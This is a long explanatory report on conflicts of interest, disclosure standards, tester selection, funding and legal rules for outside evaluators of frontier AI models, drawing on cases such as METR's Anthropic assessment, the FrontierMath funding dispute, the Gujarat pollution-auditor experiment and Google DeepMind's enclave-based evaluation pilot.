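Section 2.4 requires evaluators to clearly disclose any potential conflict of interest relevant to the evaluation. They must also state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor, and whether a competitor owns part of the evaluator. The rules on shares also cover an evaluator's spouse or partner and dependants.

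Most of section 2.4 is about disclosure, so an evaluator can have a serious conflict and still meet the standard by reporting it. This suits a small field where almost everyone has some tie to an AI company, but readers have to decide how much each tie matters.

SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks and helped to write AEF-1, has published an account of how it applies the standard.

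| Area | What SecureBio does |
|---|---|
| Access and resources | Asks for a version close to the final product and another without safeguards, and tells readers if its access was inadequate |
| Conflicts of interest | Sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of tests, never accepts money that depends on the results, and discloses funding or the lack of it |
| Autonomy | Chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and writing of its public reports |
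| Transparency | Publishes the tests, tools, settings and results, and how long it had the model |
| Sensitive information | Lets the developer identify business secrets for redaction, but not unfavourable results, and states whether redactions affect its conclusions |

SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's where it can, so readers don't have to rely on the developer's summary. These are SecureBio's descriptions of its own conduct, but they are specific enough that a reader could notice if a report left something out.

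The AI Evaluator Forum set out stricter conditions for embedded evaluators in an open letter on 18 September 2026, which more than 100 people signed. Under its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them. Evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with those companies and should take no payment or reward that depends on their findings.

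The letter's condition on other business would matter most to evaluators that sell products. Apollo Research, for example, could breach it by selling its monitoring tool, Watcher, to a developer it evaluates. But the letter does not define "significant", and a $50,000 contract that would be trivial for Accenture could be half the income of a two-person security firm.

Anthropic set a similar condition in October, when it wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Neither the letter nor Anthropic's condition would stop an evaluator from selling its own products to other customers.

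### The evaluator who was discussing a job

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows how these rules work in practice. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, for a combined time equal to about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, which METR did mostly to analyse data.

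METR disclosed that one evaluator was in job talks with Anthropic. Because talks are not employment, METR could still answer "No" to the checklist question about working for the developer. As Bak-Coleman points out, a reader who looked only at that answer would have missed the conflict.

METR's policy has a better test. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the people involved contributed to the assessment, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. Many outsiders probably would if they learned that an evaluator might soon work for the company. The answer should also depend on what the evaluator did, since collecting figures leaves less room for bias than interpreting them.

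METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but other reasonable ways of analysing the same benchmark gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times. An evaluator could have defended either end of that range without inventing any data.

It is also unclear which result an evaluator hoping for a job would prefer. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and fast progress might attract investors but also worry regulators. The disclosure therefore gives readers a reason to be careful, but they can't tell from it which way to adjust the estimate.

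METR's disclosures about redactions are more useful because they concern particular pieces of evidence. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also quoted Anthropic's reason for the redactions, which was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A reader can see which conclusions depend on evidence that nobody outside the two organisations can check.

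An earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was done under weaker terms. It disclosed that Anthropic could redact any part of the work or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Evaluators therefore need to disclose both what power the developer had over the report and how it used that power. A reader who knew only the contract terms would have trusted the October review less than the November assessment, although METR could show far more of the evidence behind the review.

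### What does AEF-1 miss?

People involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first article by sending him AEF-1. He published a second article on 3 December 2026, arguing that the standard is full of loopholes. He illustrates them with an invented evaluator, Andy, who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves the company and sets up an organisation that evaluates it. Their father has invested in the company and funds Andy's organisation through his charity. During the evaluation, the sister offers Andy a job at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, none of the specific questions in the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of this.

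His strongest criticism is that AEF-1's employment question covers only current employment. Someone could leave a developer on Friday and start evaluating it on Monday without having to answer "Yes". By contrast, the journal *PNAS* requires authors to disclose competing interests from the 48 months before submission, and other journals have similar rules.

Bak-Coleman gives two examples. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people and contributed to its safety report on GPT-4o, then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Tom Cunningham's recent job at OpenAI does not appear in the AEF-1 checklist of METR's Frontier Risk Report. Both men have described their work for OpenAI on their websites, so neither was hiding it, but few readers will look up every contributor to a report.

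A 48-month look-back period for disclosure would be easy to add. In December 2026, it would reach back to December 2022, before the release of GPT-4, so it would cover most careers in testing modern chatbots. Banning everyone with a tie that old would be impractical, but disclosing the tie takes one line, and readers can decide for themselves that a short contract in 2023 hardly matters.

AEF-1 also does not expressly stop a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator. The evaluator would have to disclose any shares the competitor holds in it, as Goodfire would if Anthropic still owns part of it, but the condition on control applies only to the developer under evaluation. The Forum could close this gap by adding "or its direct competitors" to that condition.

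The rules on relatives leave out siblings, parents and friends, and friendships are particularly hard to police in this field. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) praises METR's candour but argues that disclosure is not enough. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

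That comparison is fair for close relationships. It would be much harder to apply to every friendship, because AI safety researchers have often studied or worked together, and a strict rule might exclude the people who best understand the models. A reasonable compromise would be for evaluators not to judge the work of a partner, relative or close friend, and to disclose more distant ties in general terms.

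Donors can be another hidden influence, because AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose their donors' shares in AI companies. The Next Web reports that money for AI safety comes from the same handful of companies, through founders' shares, employees' shares or company budgets. An evaluator could easily disclose its largest donors' known holdings, but it could not be expected to know every holding. A donor's shares may also have little effect on an individual researcher.

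Disclosure helps least with evaluators' wish to be invited back, because almost every report would include the same admission, which would not help readers choose between reports. Disclosing whether they already have an agreement for future work would be more informative. For example, Transluce has disclosed that the details of its next assessment at OpenAI are not yet settled, which suggests that OpenAI has more influence over Transluce than if the contract were already signed.

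Bak-Coleman's criticisms are mostly convincing, but they concern AEF-1's specific questions. AEF-1 also includes a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which would cover Andy's job offer and probably his sister's shares. But this duty relies on evaluators to recognise their own conflicts, and people are bad at this. A direct question such as "Have you discussed a job with the developer in the past year?" is harder to overlook.

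In the September letter, the Forum called for standards such as AEF-1 to be developed further and wrote that "far more work will be necessary". It may still revise AEF-1, since the December article is only days old.

### Must testers disclose what they gain from early access?

None of these rules appears to require testers to disclose the research or products they produce using early access. The AEF-1 questions that critics and evaluators have discussed concern shares, jobs and control. SecureBio's published practices cover funding and other conflicts in general but don't mention papers or products.

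Official guidance does not clearly fill the gap either. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recognises that evaluators have different interests. It recommends that they report uncertainty, limitations and possible errors, and withhold details that could enable misuse. This advice is useful for improving the quality of reports, but a tester could follow it without telling competitors about a product they were about to launch.

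The gap probably exists because these rules were meant to stop developers from influencing evaluators. The rivals who lose out from a tester's head start had little say in them. The general duty in AEF-1 might cover a product whose sales depend on the findings. It is less likely to cover an unrelated product that benefits from several weeks' practice with the model, because that product gives the tester no reason to distort the report.

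Medical journals have gone further. The standard form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors covers patents that authors have planned, applied for or obtained, as well as shares and consulting fees. A similar form for AI testers could ask two questions:

- What do you plan to publish or sell that uses anything you learned from this access?
- When did you start working on it?

The start date helps separate a tester's existing plans from ideas that came out of the test. A start-up that had been working on a feature for a year gained less from early access than one that thought of it during the second week of testing.

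Disclosure could help competitors complain to the developer, and it would give researchers some of the data they need to measure how much testers gain from early access, though it cannot make up for the time competitors lost.

### How FrontierMath's funding came out late

The dispute over the FrontierMath benchmark shows what can happen when disclosure comes late. The research group Epoch AI released this set of very hard, original math problems in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write it. Epoch kept nearly all the problems secret so that AI models could not learn the answers in training.

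On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of the FrontierMath benchmark, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch updated its FrontierMath paper at the same time to acknowledge OpenAI's support. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this at the time.

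Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said in January 2025 that the contract had stopped Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

In this case the developer had the head start instead of the tester, because OpenAI had early access to the test that its competitors lacked. It could have gained an advantage without training on the problems, for example by checking which methods raised o3's score. There is no public evidence that OpenAI cheated, but outsiders couldn't rule it out when the score was published.

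Epoch then explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025) that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and announced a set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. When Epoch released a harder set of about 50 problems later that year, it disclosed OpenAI's funding and withheld 20 of the problems from the company.

Holding problems back is better than a promise because it lets people check whether a model has seen the answers. If a model solved 25% of the problems whose answers OpenAI had and only 5% of the others, people would suspect that it had. The check could reveal widespread memorisation but not a small advantage, because a score of 25% on 50 problems has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

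Epoch ran its own test of o3 after the model's public release in April 2025, and o3 scored about 10%. The December score could still be accurate. The released model was a different version from the one OpenAI tested in December, and Epoch used a newer set of problems and probably less computing power.

The delay harmed the mathematicians most, because some of them might have refused to take part if they had known who was paying. The disclosure to readers in December came too late for the mathematicians to make that choice. Testers' colleagues and research volunteers have a similar claim to know about a developer's role before they start work.

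### Can disclosure make advice worse?

Experiments have found that disclosing a conflict can leave people worse off. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked students to estimate the value of the coins in several jars. These students saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate guesses. They got advice from other students, who could examine the jars closely.

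Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, so they had no conflict of interest. Others earned more when the guess was high. The researchers told only some of the estimators about this conflict.

| What the adviser earned money for | Average advice | Estimator's average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | About $16.50 | About $14 |
| High guesses, with the conflict undisclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
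| High guesses, with the conflict disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

The estimators were more cautious when they knew about the conflict, guessing about $6 below the advice on average, compared with $3 when they did not know. But the advisers had raised their advice by $4, which more than cancelled out the extra caution. Estimators made their largest errors and earned the least when they knew about the conflict.

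The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say, and also because they feel free to do so once they have given a warning. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found a similar pattern in a 2011 study in which people estimated house prices.

These results apply only partly to AI testing. The student advisers had no reputation to protect and no professional duty to the estimators, and nobody would review their advice later. METR's staff have all of these reasons to be careful. But readers of a report on an unreleased model share the estimators' main difficulty, because they cannot look closely at the model themselves.

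Later studies found that disclosure can help. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that conflicted with the interests of the people they advised. Advisers were more likely to turn it down if they would have to disclose it. In 2019, Sah found that disclosure could reduce bias when it reminded advisers of a professional duty to put their clients first.

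Research on whether disclosure helps medical readers is mixed. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 doctors summaries of invented drug trials and varied the stated funder. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when a company had funded its trial as when the US National Institutes of Health had. They also rated company-funded trials lower even when the methods were strong, so disclosure can lead readers to distrust good evidence.

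In a randomised trial at the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, John and colleagues (2019) showed authors' conflict-of-interest statements to some peer reviewers and withheld them from others. Across about 1,500 manuscripts, seeing the statements had almost no effect on how reviewers rated quality. The reviewers may have judged each study on its methods, or they may not have known how much to adjust for a conflict.

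The experiments suggest that testers should disclose their interests before they get access, while they can still drop those interests. The METR evaluator could have postponed the job talks or left the team. Once the work is finished, readers can only guess how much to discount it. The final report should still describe the conflict in enough detail for readers to tell which findings it might have affected.

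### A sample disclosure for a tester with a start-up

Suppose the founder of a start-up that sells contract-review software to law firms tests a new model before release. The founder's task is to find out whether the model leaks confidential text from one client's documents to another. The report could end with the sentence "The author runs a company that uses AI", which is true but almost useless. A better disclosure might read as follows, with invented details:

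> The tester owns 60% of a company that sells contract-review software to law firms. The software runs on this developer's models, which cost the company about $40,000 a year. The developer paid the tester $6,000 for this assessment, whatever the findings. The tester had access for 18 days, beginning 25 days before the model's release. No one else at the company used the model or saw the results before release. The company plans to launch a tool next month for contracts of more than 300 pages. It began the tool five months before the tester had access. The tester did not work on it during the assessment but now leads the project. The report rates the risk of leaks as low. A higher rating would probably have reduced the company's sales. A second tester, with no financial interest in the model, repeated the leak tests and agreed with the rating. In the past four years, the tester has not worked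 for an AI developer or owned shares in one. The tester is not discussing a job or further contract with this developer or its competitors. The developer reviewed the report for 10 days and removed two passages, neither of which affects the conclusions.

The sentence about sales is the most useful because readers can learn from it which finding to check more closely and which way the tester might have been biased. The $40,000 bill shows that the company depends on the developer as a supplier, a tie that would not come up if testers were asked only about shares or jobs. Competitors can use the dates to work out the head start. They can also see that the company had planned its new tool before the test, although the tester may now know better ways to build it.

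Competitors would have to trust the tester's word on when a project began unless the tester had recorded the date earlier. The tester could give the developer a dated list of current projects before getting access, and the developer could publish the relevant entries when the tester's start-up launches its tool. This would keep the start-up's plans private until the launch and make it harder for the tester to claim that an idea from the test came before it.

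The tester would also need the developer's permission to publish some of these details if the contract makes its terms confidential. A developer that wants readers to trust its outside testers should agree to the wording of the disclosure before the work begins, when neither side knows what the tester will find.

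## Who should choose and pay the testers?

Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. The most common conflict arises because developers usually choose their own testers and often pay them. Having someone else choose or pay the testers could make reports more honest, but it may not help researchers who lack early access.

### How do developers choose testers now?

Developers still begin much of their pre-release testing by inviting people whose work they already know. The deepest access seems to depend most on such ties. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that usually only evaluators with "deep relationships" with a developer, such as its own employees, obtain copies of a leading model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They are in a good position to know, since half of the 30 authors list Google as an affiliation.

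Some developers also take applications, as OpenAI did for its Red Teaming Network until 1 December 2023. Besides expertise, OpenAI looked for a diverse background and fluency in more than one language. Admission only made a person eligible for projects. Members might work just a few hours a year, and some projects involved models that were already public, so a member could go a whole year without seeing an unreleased model.

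In December 2024, OpenAI opened applications for a separate early-access programme for safety researchers, which it described as an addition to its formal safety testing and red teaming. Applicants could propose their own studies, so they were in effect competing for a head start on that research.

Developers also lack a good way to judge unfamiliar applicants. At a workshop in October 2024, OpenAI's Lama Ahmad said there was no clear framework for deciding which outside evaluators to trust on which subjects, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Without one, even a developer that doesn't want to favour its friends may choose people it already knows.

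### Do connections help applicants?

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known evidence of favouritism. Its 23 authors, many of whom had tested AI models themselves, report a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's access programmes. Researchers without connections might hear nothing or be rejected without explanation. The paper adds that companies may simply have had too many applications and too few people to read them.

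This evidence is weak. It comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. The authors did not count how many applicants with and without contacts got in, and they acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who gave up on safety research or never tried it. The paper is also about models that are already public, so it can only suggest what happens before a release.

Developers could help show whether personal connections affect selection by publishing their acceptance rates. If 40% of applicants who knew someone at the company got in, compared with 10% of the rest, the company would need to explain the difference. The well-connected applicants might have been better researchers, so the fairest comparison would be between people with similar records.

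OpenAI has made some improvements. Before the paper came out in March 2024, the company responded to a draft by extending its legal protection for outside researchers to cover work on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research. Its early-access call that December gave people without contacts at least a formal way to apply.

Selection for the most privileged roles has changed less. METR and Apollo had tested OpenAI's models before it chose them as embedded evaluators in November 2026, and Goodfire employs a former OpenAI researcher. These ties could be a sign of favouritism, but they would also be likely if OpenAI wanted the most experienced people in a small field.

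### Open calls, lotteries and rotation

The simplest reform is an open call in which the developer publishes its selection criteria and gives unsuccessful applicants a reason. This reduces the advantage of knowing the right person, but the people chosen still get a head start. An open call also takes weeks, which is hard to plan around a moving launch date, and competitors may infer from it that a new model is close. A standing pool like the Red Teaming Network avoids the delay and the signal to competitors, though the developer would still need to explain how it picks people from the pool.

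The developer could also let an outside organisation choose the testers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities, nonprofits or a public body such as the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource could approve researchers. Each partner would receive its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse traced to them. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. Their proposal is for released models, but it could work for early access too. Longpre and colleagues warn that a company could still work with only a handful of partners, or leave out organisations that criticise it.

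A lottery among qualified applicants removes favouritism at the last stage. Nobody can win a place by being agreeable, and a researcher's ability has no bearing on whether they lose the draw. Selection is also weaker evidence of ability, so a security firm would find it harder to advertise its place as a mark of quality.

The main drawback of a lottery is that it can miss a vital skill. Suppose 30 applicants qualify for five places, and three of them are experts on nerve agents. A simple draw would leave out all three 57% of the time. The developer can avoid this by holding a separate draw for each specialism.

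Rotation limits how often the same tester can work for the same developer. It keeps the advantage of early access from building up with one group, and it weakens the motive to please a developer who cannot invite the tester back. However, a tester may still want a reputation for leniency, because other developers might hear of it. Rotation also loses useful experience, since someone who tested the previous model knows where to look for old flaws in the new one.

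### Letting more people in

Using several testers at once makes it harder for one of them to hide or exaggerate a flaw. If three testers call a flaw serious and a fourth calls it trivial, the fourth has to explain why. This works only if the testers write their reports separately and the developer publishes all of them, so that it can't quote only the one it likes. Using several testers also costs more, and it leaves researchers outside the programme further behind.

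A developer could instead give competing researchers access for their own studies when the testers start work, which would remove the testers' head start over everyone admitted. In the earlier race against nine rivals, a tester who started four weeks before release had a 40% chance of publishing first. Letting the rivals in one week before release would lower that only to 33%. They would need to start at nearly the same time as the tester, when the model is least finished and the developer most wants to keep it secret.

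The developer also cannot identify every rival. It might admit nine researchers who study deception in AI models and overlook a tenth who decided last month to study it too. Businesses would be even harder to include, because a start-up would have to reveal its product plans to show that it was competing with a tester.

Uninvited researchers may find that a developer's terms of service forbid the behaviour they want to study. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. In one case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work.

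They propose that companies make two promises, which they call safe harbours. Under the legal one, a company agrees not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under the technical one, it makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and offers an independent review or a proper appeal if it does. They insist that the company should not be the only judge of good faith, as it was under Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time. Neither promise would protect researchers from criminal charges.

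Safe harbours cannot remove a head start, because they apply only after release. They do more to keep invited testers honest, because they let other people check the testers' findings soon after release. They could even leave uninvited researchers slightly further behind in publishing. Under the proposed rules, researchers who find a dangerous flaw keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days after reporting it. A red teamer who reported the same flaw two months before release would have only about one month left to wait at release. Starting the period for everyone when the first person reports the flaw would fix this.

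### Who could pay instead?

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading AI company pay a fixed share of its AI investment into a common fund. The share might be 0.05%, which Koivula and Tlaie estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, decide which assessors qualify, and choose and pay them. Assessors would also rotate and have a protected channel for reporting interference.

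Such a fund removes assessors' most obvious reason to please a particular developer. Assessors would still depend on the industry as a whole, because companies could stop contributing if they disliked the results. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, to provide the first money, so the nonprofit's early survival would depend on the companies its assessors were judging. Fixing contributions several years ahead would reduce this risk.

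The fund might also be too small to compete for good evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in evaluation. Good evaluators might prefer to work for whoever can pay that much, leaving the fund to choose from the rest.

In a simpler version, the developer still pays the testers but doesn't choose them. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), has raised the idea that "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of models from several of these companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Free access is a much smaller tie than a fee, but a developer could still withdraw it.

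Publicly funded government institutes can avoid these problems and also test for harms that matter in their own country. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, for example, has tested a Google model with private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. A company in California would probably have found these prompts hard to write.

Government institutes have weaknesses too. A ministry that hopes to attract AI investment may not welcome a harsh report. Where testing is voluntary, an institute needs the developer to grant it access. Institutes also have limited capacity, and even the British one has tested only about ten models a year on average. Government researchers may also publish their own papers, so public funding does not by itself remove the head start that early access gives them.

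### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that these changes can make reports more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with a high risk of pollution had to hire and pay a private firm to audit them each year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state regulator that tested what happened when factories no longer hired and paid their own auditors.

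In factories under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of soot and dust readings were above the legal limit, while independent checks found that 59% were. Auditors often charged less than it cost to take the readings, which suggests that some never took them. This happened even though an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

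The experiment covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900, nearly double the usual price and enough to cover the work.
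- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these checks. The most accurate half earned 50% more per audit than the least accurate quarter.

The results for the two groups of factories were very different.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
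| Auditors' soot and dust readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Independent readings in the same narrow range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

False reports therefore fell by about 80%. About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution showed no clear change.

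Honest reports reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to act on them. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme violations, so factories slightly over the limit had little reason to change.

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly on the factories in the new system. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding better auditors. This is encouraging for AI, where there are few qualified testers.

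The researchers introduced the first three parts together, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. The accuracy bonus probably had its own effect, since the pollution that auditors reported rose sharply when it began. Rotation alone was clearly not enough, because the old system had a version of it and still produced many false reports.

### Would the same system work for AI?

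Central payment would be fairly easy to copy, and so would spot checks on some tests. If a tester reports that a model answered 12 out of 200 dangerous questions, a second tester can put the same questions to the same version. The developer would have to keep that version unchanged until the check was finished. Random selection matters because a tester who doesn't know which fifth of the results will be checked has to be careful with all of them.

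Open-ended red teaming is harder to check because two good testers may find different flaws. An accuracy bonus that rewarded agreement could do harm, because a tester who found a rare and serious flaw that the second tester missed would look inaccurate. It would be better to reward testers when someone else can reproduce their reported flaws from their notes. This would discourage exaggeration, but it would not catch a tester who left a flaw out.

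The small number of testers makes random assignment much weaker. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Suppose only six organisations can test a model for scheming, and two of them have financial ties to the developer and one has ties to its competitor. That leaves three to draw from, so each would test about one in three of the developer's models. They would all know this, so they would still have some motive to stay on good terms with the developer.

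The checkers also need to be separate from the testers. In Gujarat the engineering colleges could never audit these factories themselves, so they had no reason to go easy on a future client or to make a competitor look bad. If METR and Apollo checked each other's work, each might hesitate to embarrass the other. Government institutes may be more useful as checkers than as the main testers, since repeating a fifth of the tests takes much less staff time than running them all.

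The regulator also required factories to accept the new auditors, whereas a developer that takes part voluntarily can withdraw if it dislikes the tester it is assigned. Even if the law required developers to accept testers whom a central fund picked at random and paid, those testers would still see the model before everyone else and could use what they learned for their own research or business. Gujarat's auditors had no such opportunity, because early access to a textile factory has little value.

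### Google DeepMind's "double-blind" test

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot that dealt with secrecy rather than how testers are chosen. An evaluator who tests a model over the internet normally sends its questions to the developer's computers, where they could end up in a later model's training data. The alternative is for the developer to hand over the model's weights, which it cannot risk losing. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way to keep the questions secret from the developer and the weights secret from the evaluator.

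AVERI tested the model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that builds AI benchmarks. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's institute ran its own test separately. Neither evaluator could see the model's weights. OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the pilot's software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could not see the prompts or the model's answers.

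The test ran inside a secure enclave, a part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into. Its chip contains secret numbers from the factory and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory. It also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. If anyone changes the software, the fingerprint changes too. Trask and colleagues describe how the two sides use this:

1. One side starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
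2. Both sides check the fingerprint to make sure the enclave is running the software they agreed on.
3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads its prompts, each in encrypted form.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may hide parts of its own code, but the hidden parts may use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
5. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whomever they agreed should receive them.

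The pilot did not fully meet this design. Some of Google's code used private functions, so nobody outside Google could check all of it, and AVERI accepted this. The enclave also ran in Google's cloud, and Google's services verified the fingerprint. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google somewhat, though much less than if it had sent Google the questions. Encryption slows the computing by less than 5%, and most of the cost came from legal agreements and code review.

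The pilot could not have limited a head start, because the model had been on general release since July 2025. In this form, the method would do little to limit one even with an unreleased model. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers, so they would have learned what the model could do and which prompts got past its safeguards. They could have used that knowledge in a paper or a product without seeing the weights.

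A stricter version could limit the head start by grading the answers automatically inside the enclave and releasing only a score. Knowing that a model gave 14 harmful answers out of 1,000 would be little help to an evaluator building a product. But the evaluator could not read the answers to check the grading, or follow up a strange reply with a new question. This setup would suit a fixed set of questions much better than red teaming, which depends on improvising such follow-ups.

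The pilot is more useful against the opposite problem, in which a developer sees the test early. With a working enclave, Epoch AI could have tested o3 without showing OpenAI the FrontierMath problems, so it would not have had to rely on a verbal promise that OpenAI would not train on them.

The name "double-blind" could mislead readers. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the researchers who assess them know who received the drug, which keeps their hopes from influencing the results. AVERI knew whose model it was grading, so an evaluator who wanted to please Google could have done so. AVERI took no payment for the work, according to MINT Research, and gave Google a confidential report. The partners published no safety score, so the public has learned that the method can work but not how the model performed.

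### How many people can share a secret?

Wider access is fairer, but each additional tester might leak something. As testers are added, the chance of finding a flaw and the chance of a leak grow at different rates. Suppose, for example, that each tester independently has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw and a 1% chance of leaking the model's secrets.

| Number of testers | Chance that at least one finds the flaw | Chance that at least one leaks |
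|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% |
| 5 | 83% | 5% |
| 10 | 97% | 10% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 63% |

On these numbers, going from one tester to 10 is well worth the risk, but going to 100 adds a lot of danger and finds almost nothing new. Real testers are not independent, though, and 10 people with the same training may all miss the same flaw, so a developer that wants a small group should make it varied. There is therefore a practical as well as a moral argument for open selection, because a developer that invites only people it knows will tend to get people who think alike.

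Some leaks also do more harm than others. A leaked launch date is embarrassing, but stolen weights could be disastrous, and a version without safeguards could help someone build a weapon. A developer could therefore let many researchers query the version with safeguards, which it can switch off at any time, and let only a few testers use the version without them, in a secure room. Most of the competing researchers could begin their studies with the safeguarded version.

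Developers can also use security as an excuse to keep out critics. A developer that cites security should be able to name the specific risk and explain why the chosen testers do not pose it. For example, a general appeal to security is a poor reason to deny a university group with good security the same access as a commercial firm.

The problem is hardest when a developer never releases the model, because the testers' head start has no fixed end and the developer has its strongest reasons for secrecy. Early in 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its latest Mythos model to the public, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting on how outsiders can check AI systems without unrestricted access. In such cases, the most openness a developer can safely offer may be a few extra research places, filled by a draw among qualified applicants and limited to asking questions.

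## What do the law and official rules require?

Most of the limits on testers described so far come from contracts and voluntary standards, which a developer can rewrite or drop. Laws are harder to avoid, but few concern outside testers. As of December 2026, no AI law in the European Union or the United States limits what a tester chosen by the developer may do with early access. General laws on trade secrets and insider trading cover some abuses.

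| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it means for outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its 2026 rules on evaluations | In force | The European Commission can appoint independent experts and make a developer give them access |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Large developers must report what part outside evaluators played |
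| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's law |
| Federal AI safety bills | Drafts | Nothing yet |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies agree to hire an external auditor or evaluator |
| Insider-trading and trade-secret law | In force | Testers may not secretly trade shares on what they learn, or take the developer's secrets for their own use |

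### The European Union

Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them for serious risks, including by trying to make them misbehave, but they can do this testing themselves. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks its obligations up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary Code of Practice. The code goes further, committing signatories to use independent external evaluators as well as run their own tests. They can skip the external evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days.

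Evaluators are qualified under the code if they meet three conditions:

- They know the risk in question well and have the skill and experience to test models for it.
- They have suitable information security.
- They have agreed to protect any commercial secrets they need to see.

These three conditions cover competence and secrecy, so a tester could meet them all and still have a product ready to sell on release day. The public call does more to make access fair, but developers may look for testers in other ways.

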